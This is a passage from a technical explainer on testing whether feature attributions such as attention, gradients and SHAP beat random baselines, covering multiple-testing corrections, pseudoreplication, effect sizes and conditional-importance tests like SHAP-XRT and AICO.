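To find out which explanations are good, the tester needs a p-value for each input. If none of 200 explanations is informative, testing them all at 0.05 will still produce about ten false positives. If 30 of the 200 pass and most of the 200 are uninformative, perhaps a third of those 30 passed by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 200 tests an explanation needs a p-value of 0.05/200, or 0.00025, or less to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent, but it misses many good explanations. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the explanations that pass, at least when the tests are independent. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/200, the second with 0.05 × 2/200, and so on. The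 largest p-value that is within its limit passes, along with every smaller one. If the 24 smallest p-values are all 0.005 or less, all 24 pass, because the limit for the 24th is 0.006.

Correcting for multiple tests requires many more random draws. With 99 draws per input, no p-value can be below 0.01, so no explanation can pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025 for 200 inputs. Reaching that threshold takes 3,999 draws per input, or about 800,000 model runs in total. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict, but with 99 draws, no explanation passes unless at least 40 of the 200 reach the minimum p-value of 0.01. Basu and Chakraborty test large language models with 500 texts, 50 draws each and a Benjamini-Hochberg level of 0.10. With those settings, no text can pass unless at least 99 do. A finding that no explanation is significant may therefore mean only that the tester drew too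 few baselines.

The shortened formula without the added ones is most misleading here, because it can give a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any correction. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of zero.

Trying several test statistics and reporting the best one is another form of multiple testing. With three independent statistics, a worthless explanation has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one test at 0.05. Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose one main measure before the experiment and to report the others whether or not they look good.

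### Repeated runs counted as evidence

The paired tests all assume that the observations are independent. Suppose a tester compares the explanation for each of 25 photographs with 40 random explanations, and the real explanations win 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the p-value would be below one in a billion. But suppose the real explanation wins all 40 comparisons on 15 photographs and loses all 40 on the other ten. The evidence is then 15 wins out of 25, with a p-value of 0.21. Using more random explanations per photograph shows more precisely how each real explanation compares with random ones, but the sample size is still 25.

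Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. In Krishnamachari's example, a student records a million data packets from one run of a network simulation and computes a standard error as if there had been a million experiments. His usual remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number, then do the statistics on those numbers.

The size of the error depends on how similar the repeated results for each task are. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of how prediction methods performed during the COVID-19 pandemic, ran each of eight tasks 50 times, giving 400 results. Differences between tasks accounted for 67.5 per cent of the variation. Dividing 400 by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.675, or 34.1, shows that these results are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites earlier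 work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times as large as the naive ones. In that case, a difference of one correct standard error would appear to be more than three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) supplies formulas for paired comparisons that account for results being grouped in this way.

Miscounting independent samples can reverse a test's conclusion. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately reports one comparison of training methods with both the wrong and the correct count. The difference is significant only when the 90 pairs are treated as independent, which overstates the sample size roughly tenfold. Results can still be significant with a correct count. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) averages 15 results for each dataset into one, leaving eight numbers for each of five kinds of data-preparation error. Three of the five effects remain significant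 after a correction for multiple tests.

With so few observations, the choice of test matters more. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) points out that a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs or 0.0078 with eight. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.005, so no comparison can reach significance even with eight pairs.

Retraining causes the same problem for concept explanations. The original test for concept vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), applies a t-test to the scores from typically 500 training runs. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that such a t-test gave a false positive for every irrelevant concept they checked. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that the variance of the average score is inversely proportional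 to the number of runs. But with enough runs, even a trivial departure from the neutral score can be statistically significant in a t-test.

### Significant but tiny

Suppose a tester compares each of 2,500 explanations with one random draw, and the explanations win 1,300 times, or 52 per cent of the time. Coin tosses would give 1,250 wins on average, with a standard deviation of 25. The result is two standard deviations above chance (z = 2), and the one-sided p-value is 0.023. The explanations pass the test, although they lose to a random draw 48 per cent of the time.

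A win rate of 60 per cent on 100 inputs also gives z = 2 and about the same p-value, but the advantage over chance is five times as large, so testers need to report an effect size as well. Krishnamachari recommends giving it with a 95 per cent confidence interval. For the 2,500 inputs, the interval runs from 50.0 to 54.0 per cent, which rules out a large advantage. The p-value alone does not rule that out.

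The win rate is one effect size, but it does not show how much the explanation wins or loses by. In the earlier example with 70 small wins and 30 larger losses, the win rate was 70 per cent but the mean difference was negative. The mean difference is therefore worth reporting too, in the units of the test statistic. Many researchers also divide it by a standard deviation to compare results across measures. That ratio can be large when the random explanations all score nearly the same, even if the real one barely changes the model's output.

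In a small study, by contrast, a useful explanation may fail to reach significance. *Disagreeing Rationales* notes that with its roughly ten pairs, only relatively large effects are likely to reach significance. A one-sided sign test at the 0.05 level needs about 150 inputs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent, and about 3,900 for the same chance of detecting a true win rate of 52 per cent.

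### Flaws in the test statistic

A correctly computed p-value still depends on the statistic the tester chose. Suppose a different loan model gives 0.8 to anyone with a high salary or large savings, adds 0.2 for many years at the same address, and doesn't use the other nine columns. One applicant has all three and scores 1. One attribution ranks salary as the most important column, and another ranks the address first.

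Salary is the better explanation on sufficiency, since keeping only the salary gives a score of 0.8 and keeping only the address gives 0.2. But the address is better on comprehensiveness. Removing it lowers the score to 0.8, while removing the salary leaves the score at 1 because of the savings. Among all 12 columns, salary has a p-value of 2/12, or 0.17, on sufficiency, where only savings does as well. Its p-value on comprehensiveness is 1, because every column does at least as well. Over many such applicants, the test would strongly support the salary explanation on sufficiency and give it no support on comprehensiveness, however many baselines the tester drew.

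Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third, infidelity, squares the difference between the change in output that an attribution's scores predict and the actual change. They argue that the choice of measure depends partly on what the explanation is meant to claim and how people will use it. Their case study is the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They conclude that the purpose and legal form of these notices justify some choices in one bank's proposed procedure but leave others open.

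## Does a feature attribution pick better features than chance?

Researchers have compared feature attributions with random ones since at least 2015. Four early comparisons, on photographs, texts, tables and climate maps, used averages without a formal test.

### Comparisons of averages

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, covered photographs with noise, one block of 9 by 9 pixels at a time, starting with the block that a heatmap ranked highest. After each block they recorded how far the network's score had dropped. They stopped at 100 blocks, or 15.7 per cent of the picture, and averaged the drops. A better heatmap gives a larger average because the score drops sooner. For comparison, they also covered the blocks in random order. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the procedure ten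 times to reduce the effect of the noise.

One of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the network's score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. It beat random order on all three collections. A gradient-based method beat random order on one collection of scenes, at least for the first blocks, but did worse than random on another, although the same network classified both. The network had learned from photographs like those in the first collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were less informative for unfamiliar photographs. They write that a third method "significantly outperforms the random baseline", but they report only averaged curves, with no statistical test or p-value.

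In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) made comprehensiveness and sufficiency the standard removal scores for text. They computed each score for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and took the average. They also ranked the tokens at random and reported the average scores over ten runs, but without error estimates or a test. Because the original results include these random averages, Basu and Chakraborty are too harsh when they write that benchmarks like ERASER don't show whether an attribution outperforms random tokens.

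Those averages already showed that attention did not always beat random ranking. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention did worse than random in three of the seven datasets and tied in one. On e-SNLI, for example, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 0.583 and random ranking scored 0.487. LIME, which fits a simple model to the main model's predictions on altered copies of the text, beat random on both scores in all seven datasets. It may have an advantage in such tests because it learns from altered inputs.

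Some of the differences are too small to interpret without error estimates. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random attributions. The model did poorly on that task, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that attributions for poorly performing models tend to differ little from random ones.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, added standard errors to a similar comparison for tables of data. One of their models applied logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to home-equity credit. They changed the features that each attribution ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability moved. Across 1,000 cases, the average change was 0.039 for random scores, 0.076 for gradients and 0.045 for SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to what each contributes in combination with the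 others. All three standard errors round to 0.00 at two decimals, so gradients clearly beat random scores, but SHAP's lead of 0.006 over random scores is too small to judge at that precision.

SHAP's numbers may still be correct. In a model like this, a feature's SHAP score is essentially its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. So a heavily weighted feature gets a score near zero when the applicant's value is close to average, even though changing that value would move the prediction.

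Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting. It places an attribution on a scale from random to perfect. If a perfect attribution would score 1, the formula is:

skill = (score of the attribution − score of a random one) / (1 − score of a random one)

A skill of 0 means an attribution did no better than random, and a negative skill means it did worse. The reported skills are averages over 50 attributions, for networks that assigned global temperature maps to decades. They have standard errors but no formal test.

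Gradients and three related methods had positive skill on one faithfulness measure, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels, but negative skill on another, which replaces random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the resulting change in output. Bommer and colleagues explain that a gradient shows how the output would respond to a change in a pixel's value, so the effect of replacing the pixel also depends on how the new value differs from the old one.

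### A test for each text

ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), which Basu and Chakraborty published in March 2026, is the test behind the film-review example. Its test statistic, the share of the prediction that the selected words keep, is called normalized score retention, or NSR:

NSR = (score with the selected words − score for an empty text) / (score for the full text − score for an empty text)

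An NSR of 1 means the selected words get the same score as the full text, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. NSR can exceed 1, for example when a few words of praise get a higher score than the full review.

In the example, the pair selected by attention, "gorgeous" and "seductive", has an NSR of 0.79 and beats 46 of 50 random pairs. The exact p-value is (1 + 4) / (50 + 1) = 5/51, or about 0.098. Basu and Chakraborty describe this win rate as strong faithfulness, but the result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

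They also compute an effect size by subtracting the random sets' average NSR from the attribution's NSR and dividing by the standard deviation of the random sets' NSRs. Within one text, normalization changes neither the win rate nor the effect size, provided the full text scores higher than the empty one, because the same two reference scores apply to the real and random sets. Normalization only makes the retained share easier to read.

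ICE then repeats the test with a second intervention operator, or way of removing the other words. The first operator deletes them. The second, retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. The film review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the NSR falls to 0.39. The win rate falls to 68 per cent, which gives a p-value of 17/51, or 0.33.

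### Worse than random

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The models have 1.5 to 8 billion learned weights, which is small by late-2026 standards. The four English tasks were e-SNLI, sorting news stories by topic (AG News), and judging the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and of full-length reviews (IMDB). For 500 texts per task, they ranked the tokens by attention or by gradients and kept the top 20 per cent. This gives 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method for each operator.

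With deletion, the average win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 cases. Fourteen of those used gradient attributions and four used attention. The lowest average win rate was 29.5 per cent, for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI.

Eighteen of the 56 win rates fall below 50 per cent, fewer than the 28 or so expected if every attribution were random. Attention accounts for four of the 18, out of 28 win rates, and gradients for the other 14, also out of 28. Six of the 18 lie within three points of 50, and several of the 95 per cent confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty publish extend four to six points either way.

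But chance doesn't explain the extremes. A win rate of 29.5 per cent is far below 50, and gradients also produced the highest win rate, 97.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. Gradients seem to work very well in some settings and to pick consistently poor words in others. In four film-review sentences that Basu and Chakraborty examined, Llama 3.1's gradients selected words such as "a" and "uses", and beat none of the random sets. A random set would sometimes include one of the adjectives.

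Ties also lower the win rates, because ICE counts only outright wins. If a text has five words and the attribution keeps one, a random draw picks that same word one time in five, so a random attribution would have an expected win rate of 40 per cent instead of 50. The problem nearly disappears in longer texts, since there are 4,845 ways to choose four tokens out of 20.

Human judgement did not help to identify the better attributions, since the win rates had almost no correlation with how well the selected words matched the words annotators had marked. This held for attention and gradients separately. Basu and Chakraborty estimated that they had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14.

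### Deletion and replacement disagree

The choice of operator made the largest difference for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention's win rate was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement. These are some of the attention results:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
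| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The choice of operator can also change which attribution method looks better. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate for gradients was 83.7 per cent with deletion and 83.4 per cent with replacement. Attention was slightly ahead of gradients with deletion but about 41 percentage points behind with replacement.

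The 44-point drop is nearly twice the next-largest change. In half of the 28 attention results, changing the operator moved the win rate by less than three points.

Neither operator produces natural text. Deletion leaves fragments, and very little of a long review remains after it removes 80 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty think this is why most models had higher win rates with replacement on the long IMDB reviews. Replacement preserves the length, but the new words can themselves affect the prediction. On e-SNLI, for instance, a word from another text could make two sentences seem to contradict each other.

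The filter for replacement words that could hint at the label is incomplete. Basu and Chakraborty found that it contained no topic words for AG News. Of 490 texts checked, about 18 (3.7 per cent) contained such a word. Their win rates differed from those of the other texts by three points, which was not statistically significant, but with so few affected texts the check could have detected only a large difference.

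Removing or replacing tokens to test an explanation can distort the result in a predictable direction, as happens with detectors of machine-written text. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) removed the tokens that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, assuming that this changes a detector's verdict more often than removing random tokens. They point out that people accidentally leave out words, so a detector may treat a missing word as evidence of a human author. Replacing words instead doesn't solve this, because random replacements also made texts look more human-written to the detectors.

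Schoenegger and colleagues therefore added a test that deletes nothing. They combined sentences from human-written and machine-written documents and had the detector classify the combined text. If the detector labeled it "machine", the attribution scored a hit when its top-ranked token came from a machine-written sentence. This test avoids gaps within sentences, but it assumes that the detector based its label on the sentences that match that label.

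Another approach is to train the model further on altered inputs, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one in use. They prefer to leave the model unchanged, report results for both operators, and treat the gap between those results as a measure of uncertainty.

Their evidence that agreement between operators is a reliable signal is weak. It comes from what they call a validation on cases with known outcomes. In the four sentences where gradients selected words such as "a", both operators gave a win rate of 0 per cent. But that outcome is "known" only if the model doesn't rely on those words, which is a judgement about what seems plausible. For their two examples of faithful attributions, the only evidence they give of faithfulness is the high win rates themselves. Both operators also break up the grammar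 of the text, which could explain why they agree.

The comparison also depends on which operators the tester includes. Basu and Chakraborty tried masking, which replaces each unwanted word with a special placeholder token. For GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, attention's win rate was 59.8 per cent with deletion but about 13 per cent with masking. They excluded masking for this kind of model because it made the output degenerate. That decision is reasonable, but the results would have differed far more between operators if masking had been included.

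### Cut-offs and other choices

Basu and Chakraborty call an attribution "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50 per cent, "near-random" from 50 to 55, "weakly faithful" from 55 to 60, and "faithful" above 60. Apart from 50, these cut-offs are arbitrary. Basu and Chakraborty report that changing the operator moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55 per cent line. The same win rates give three crossings with the line at 50 per cent and six with it at 60.

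Very different results can also produce the same average win rate. An attribution with a win rate of 60 per cent might beat 60 per cent of the random sets on every text, or it might beat all of them on 60 per cent of the texts and none on the rest. The difference matters to someone who needs an explanation for one particular decision.

The win rate also depends on how many tokens the tester keeps. For GPT-2 on German texts, attention's win rate with deletion rose from 47.2 per cent when the tester kept a tenth of the tokens to 66.6 per cent with half. On Basu and Chakraborty's scale, the same attributions went from anti-faithful to faithful. The win rate for gradients fell from 54.5 per cent to 42.0 per cent.

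Even the wording of the prompt can change the result. Attention's win rate for GPT-2 on film-review sentences was 72.7 per cent with a standard instruction but 43.4 per cent with a minimal one. GPT-2 classified only 52 and 59 per cent of the sentences correctly with these two prompts, so the attributions were for predictions by a model that could barely do the task.

Basu and Chakraborty's results in six other languages show that the win rate also depends on the dataset. GPT-2's attention had a win rate of only 15.8 per cent on French film reviews, but 37.6 per cent on English SST-2 sentences that they machine-translated into French. In German, the translated sentences gave a lower win rate (34.1 per cent) than the original German texts (52.4 per cent). They therefore decline to rank languages by how faithful their attributions are.

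Basu and Chakraborty tested four attribution methods on BERT, an older and smaller language model, using five datasets and 100 random sets per text. In 17 of the 20 combinations of method and dataset, no individual text showed a significant result after correction for multiple tests. The exceptions were LIME on SST-2, with 11.4 per cent of texts significant, attention on IMDB, with 33.2 per cent, and gradients on IMDB, with 57.4 per cent.

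Those zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. With 100 random sets and a correction over 500 texts, no text can pass unless at least 50 do. LIME's 11.4 per cent on SST-2 is 57 texts, just above that minimum. So even where the reported rate is zero, attributions may have beaten every random set on up to about a tenth of the texts.

### Sales forecasts

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), attributions clearly beat random order. The model is a neural network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, each for one product in one shop. It forecasts the next 16 days of sales from the last 90 days of sales and promotions.

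Kechyn ranked the inputs by attribution. In a deletion test, he replaced them with neutral values, highest-ranked first, and tracked how far the forecast moved. In an insertion test, he started with all inputs neutral and restored the highest-ranked first. If the ranking is good, the forecast should change quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion. For each series, he computed the gap between the curves for the attribution's order and a random order. He used a t-test to check whether the average gap over 30 randomly chosen series differed from zero.

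The average gap was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003). SHAP compares each input with a random sample of background data, so Kechyn repeated the evaluation with five such samples. The p-value stayed below 0.001 for deletion and below 0.01 for insertion every time, which rules out a lucky background sample as the explanation. Kechyn correctly doesn't count the repetitions as extra observations.

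The advantage varied a lot between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the advantage were normally distributed, the attribution's order would do worse than random order on about 18 per cent of series for deletion and 27 per cent for insertion. Kechyn therefore claims that the method is faithful across a population of series, but not for every individual forecast.

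It is less clear which explanation passed the test. Kechyn's main proposal divides a forecast into contributions from groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions. He reveals one group at a time and records how much the forecast changes, so the contributions add up exactly to the forecast. This doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, methods built to add up pass such a check trivially. The deletion and insertion tests need a ranking of individual inputs, which seems to come from SHAP. Yet Kechyn rejected SHAP for the group contributions because it could give promotions almost no share for a product that was nearly always on promotion.

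Random order is also an easy baseline to beat for sales data. Recent days probably matter more to a forecast than days from three months ago, so a rule that ranks the latest days first might beat random order too. To show that the attribution adds information beyond recency, a tester would have to compare it with that rule.

### SHAP scores for directions inside a model

The features in an attribution can be directions inside a model instead of words or days. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on such directions in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Their SAE had 32,768 directions for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

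They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the strengths of these directions. SHAP then scored each direction for its contribution to the probe's output. To test whether the scores matched real effects, they strengthened one direction at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

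Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects over 116 directions. Random scores would have a correlation of zero on average, so this also tests whether an attribution beats chance. For both a linear probe and a small neural network probe, they ran the test once for importance, ignoring the sign of the effect, and once for the direction of the effect, including the sign.

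| Probe | Attribution | Correlation for importance | Correlation for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, while gradient × input uses only the gradient at the real input.

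Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe and two out of seven for the neural network. SHAP and the two gradient methods are mathematically identical for a linear probe, so the four significant results include the same one three times. If identical tests are counted once, two of four tests are significant for the linear probe, and four of 11 overall.

SHAP was worse than a naive baseline, the linear probe's own weights, at predicting the sign of the effect. The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged SHAP scores made this likely. For one review, a direction's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its strength in that review and its average strength in a set of reference reviews. They averaged these scores over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset as the reference reviews, so the positive and negative differences should nearly cancel. The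 average's sign then depends largely on which reviews happened to be in the two sets.

Scores for individual reviews avoid that problem. Among the directions active in a review, these scores agreed better with the sign of the measured effects than the averaged scores did in 88 per cent of 100 reviews for the linear probe and 92 per cent for the neural network. But their correlations were still low, at 0.144 and 0.094, and much of their advantage arose because the averaged scores' correlations were negative.

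The individual scores also ranked importance much better than the averaged scores, but only when Xie and Al-Moubayed included inactive directions. Switching off a direction that is already at zero has no effect, which only the individual scores take into account. Among active directions, the averaged scores did slightly better for the linear probe (0.285 against 0.202, not a significant difference) and clearly better for the neural network (0.371 against 0.077).

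The number of directions also mattered. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew 20 directions at random instead of using all 116, with ten different random seeds, and no correlation remained significant after correction. A single set of 20 is a weak test, since a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 0.05 level even without correction.

They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to 100 neutral sentences and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the directions whose strength had changed. A changed direction outranked an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so only 52 per cent of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many directions, changing each too little to detect.

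Xie and Al-Moubayed found that agreement between attribution methods is a poor substitute for such tests. For the neural network probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated with the measured effects above 0.28.

SHAP's explanation of the probe may be accurate despite these weak correlations, because SHAP explains the probe's output, while the experiment measured GPT-2's choice between two words. A direction can help a probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". In that case, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe would fail this test.

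## Which individual features in an attribution are significant?

An attribution can do well when tested as a whole because of a single feature. Suppose a loan model with 12 columns uses only late payments, and an attribution's top three columns are late payments and two that the model ignores. A random set of three columns includes late payments a quarter of the time, when it scores the same as the top three, and scores lower the rest of the time. Over a few hundred applicants, the attribution clearly beats chance, even though two of its top three columns have no effect on the model's output.

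To identify which features' scores are just noise, the tester needs a null hypothesis for each feature, roughly that its importance is zero. Researchers define zero importance in several different ways.

### Five meanings of zero importance

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates five kinds of null, which can disagree when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's files list each applicant's salary twice, from the application form and from the tax return. The two figures always agree, and the model averages them. The files also list each applicant's number of credit cards, which rises with salary but has no effect of its own on repayment. The model ignores this number.

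| Null | Zero importance means that | True of the tax-return salary? | True of credit cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The feature alone carries no information about the outcome | No | No |
| Conditional | The feature adds no information once the others are known | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based | The best possible predictions are no worse without the feature | Yes | Yes |
| Functional | Changing the feature never changes the model's output | No | Yes |
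| Causal | Changing the feature would not change the outcome | Yes | Yes |

The salary column follows an example by Raskutti and colleagues, in which two features are always equal and the model averages them. If both are 0, the output is 0. Changing only the first to 2 raises the output to 1, so the model depends on the first feature. This dependence would not be visible in real data, where the two features always match.

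The functional null is usually the right one to test for finding out what the model computes. Someone deciding which data to stop collecting needs the conditional or risk-based null instead, and could safely drop one of the salary figures but not both.

Raskutti and colleagues found that methods differed in this way in simulations. One artificial dataset had three pairs of nearly identical features, all used to generate the response. Integrated gradients gave high importance to both features in each pair. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which retrains the model without a feature and measures how much its predictions worsen, scored them only slightly higher than irrelevant features. When LOCO removed one feature of a pair, the retrained model could use the other.

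A score of zero does not always mean that a null hypothesis is true. If a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, its average output is zero at every value of the first feature. A method that plots this average will show a flat line, even though the model depends on the feature. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in integrated gradients and in some versions of SHAP.

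### SHAP-XRT

The conditional randomization test is a standard test of the conditional null. The tester repeatedly replaces one column of the data with random values drawn from its distribution given the other columns. If the column adds no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide, the real data are equivalent to one more random draw, so the tester can compute a Monte Carlo p-value. The test requires an accurate model of how the columns relate to one another, but no assumption about how the outcome depends on them.

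Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, adapted the test to a single prediction by a fixed model. The tester chooses a feature to test, such as late payments, and a set of other features to hold fixed, such as salary and debt:

1. Keep the applicant's real salary, debt and late payments. Draw the other columns from their distribution among applicants with those three values, and record the model's output.
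2. Keep only the salary and debt. Draw all the other columns, including late payments, from their distribution among applicants with those two values, and record the output.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K outputs.
4. Rank the output from step 1 among them and compute the Monte Carlo p-value, with K as the number of draws.

The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether or not late payments are fixed at their real value. The test detects only features that raise the output, but repeating the test on one minus the output detects features that lower it.

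This null differs from the functional null because it can be false even for a feature the model ignores. Suppose the model uses salary but ignores the number of credit cards, and the tester tests the number of credit cards while holding nothing else fixed. Fixing that number at a high value makes high salaries more likely in the random draws, which changes the distribution of the model's output. With enough data, the number of credit cards can then be significant in the test.

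The tester can also average many outputs at each step. Teneggi and colleagues show that, in the limit, any feature that raises the average output gets the smallest possible p-value, however small the increase.

The link to SHAP comes from the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. It is a weighted average, over every possible set of fixed features, of how much the model's average output rises when the tester fixes one more feature. If γ is the rise for one such set, and the model's output lies between 0 and 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove that with one output per step:

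expected p-value ≤ 1 − γ × K / (K + 1)

A large enough rise therefore guarantees a small p-value on average, but the bound is loose. Suppose the output is always 0.3 when late payments are not fixed and always 0.7 when they are. The p-value is then as small as it can be, but γ is 0.4, so the formula guarantees only that the p-value is below about 0.6.

For the Shapley value, the null hypothesis is that the feature makes no difference whichever other features are fixed. Teneggi and colleagues combine the p-values for all the sets of fixed features by doubling their weighted average. With many draws, the expected combined p-value is at most 2 × (1 − the Shapley value), so a Shapley value must reach about 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05 or less. If two features share the credit for a prediction equally, both of their Shapley values will normally be well below this.

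The problem appears in a demonstration on microscope images of blood, where the model detects a cell type that indicates infection and the features are the four quarters of the image. In an image with one infected cell, the quarter containing it had a Shapley value of about 1, and all eight of its tests were significant. In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. For one of these quarters, the four tests that left the other infected quarter hidden were significant, and the other four were not. The quarter clearly mattered, but a Shapley value of 0.5 guarantees only that the combined p-value is at most about 1. Teneggi and colleagues replaced hidden quarters with the average training image instead of random draws, so the example illustrates the relationship to Shapley values better than it illustrates the test.

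The full calculation also takes a lot of computation. Each feature needs a test for every possible set of the other features, which means 2,048 tests per feature with 12 features and 524,288 with 20. Teneggi and colleagues present their work as a way to understand Shapley values, not as a replacement for existing explanation methods.

### AICO

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, avoid conditional distributions by replacing the feature with a baseline value. Their test measures whether the feature improves the model's predictions, so it needs cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on:

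1. Score the model's prediction for each case, for example by its squared error with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
2. Replace the feature with a baseline value, such as its average in the training data, and score the prediction again.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.
4. Count the cases with a positive difference and apply a sign test.

The null hypothesis is that the median difference is zero or negative. The test assumes that the cases are independent and that the differences have a continuous distribution with a single median. When there are repeated observations of the same person, Giesecke and colleagues first average that person's differences. They also use a random draw to decide borderline results, so a test at the 5 per cent level has a false positive rate of exactly 5 per cent when the median is zero.

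With this score, a feature can fail the test even if the model relies on it. If a badly trained model uses a worthless column, the real values will not improve its predictions. To test reliance instead of usefulness, the tester can choose a score that measures how much the model's output changes, without comparing it to the true outcome.

A test that counts cases can miss a feature that matters for only a minority of them. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants have been bankrupt, and the baseline is the most common value, "never bankrupt". Replacing the real value with the baseline changes nothing for the other 95 per cent, so at most 5 per cent of the differences can be positive. The feature fails the test however much it helps with the applicants who have been bankrupt. For this reason, Giesecke and colleagues often use the opposite of the real value as the baseline for yes-or-no features.

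The result also depends on the values given to the other features. In one version of the test, they are all set to their averages, which makes the result independent of correlations between features. But if a model multiplies two features' deviations from their averages, the product is zero whenever either feature is at its average, so the test misses both. Giesecke and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by keeping the other features at their real values.

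In one of these, a simulated outcome depended on 12 of 19 features. Giesecke and colleagues trained a neural network on a million cases, tested it on another 500,000, and repeated the experiment ten times. At the 5 per cent level, AICO found all 12 features every time and never selected the seven irrelevant ones. LOCO also found all 12, with two false positives out of a possible 70, no more than chance would produce. AICO needs no retraining and was over a thousand times faster than LOCO.

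When the outcome was yes or no, AICO again found all 12 features, but it also selected irrelevant ones four times out of 70 at the 1 per cent level, where chance would produce about one. Giesecke and colleagues nevertheless write that the test "avoids false discoveries" in this experiment. LOCO did much worse, with 33 false positives at the 5 per cent level.

The four errors may be partly due to the size of the test set. A trained network can rely slightly on a feature that has no real connection to the outcome, and with 500,000 cases even a tiny improvement can be significant. One feature that did affect the outcome had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ in one run, although its median improvement was only about 10⁻¹⁷. Giesecke and colleagues report the median improvement with a confidence interval, which makes such cases easy to spot.

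They also applied the test to a model that predicts defaults among 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. Gender, marital status and age were significant even though the model also had each person's payment history. The model therefore predicts better with these features, but the test provides no evidence that any of them causes people to default.

### Would the top ranks survive another run?

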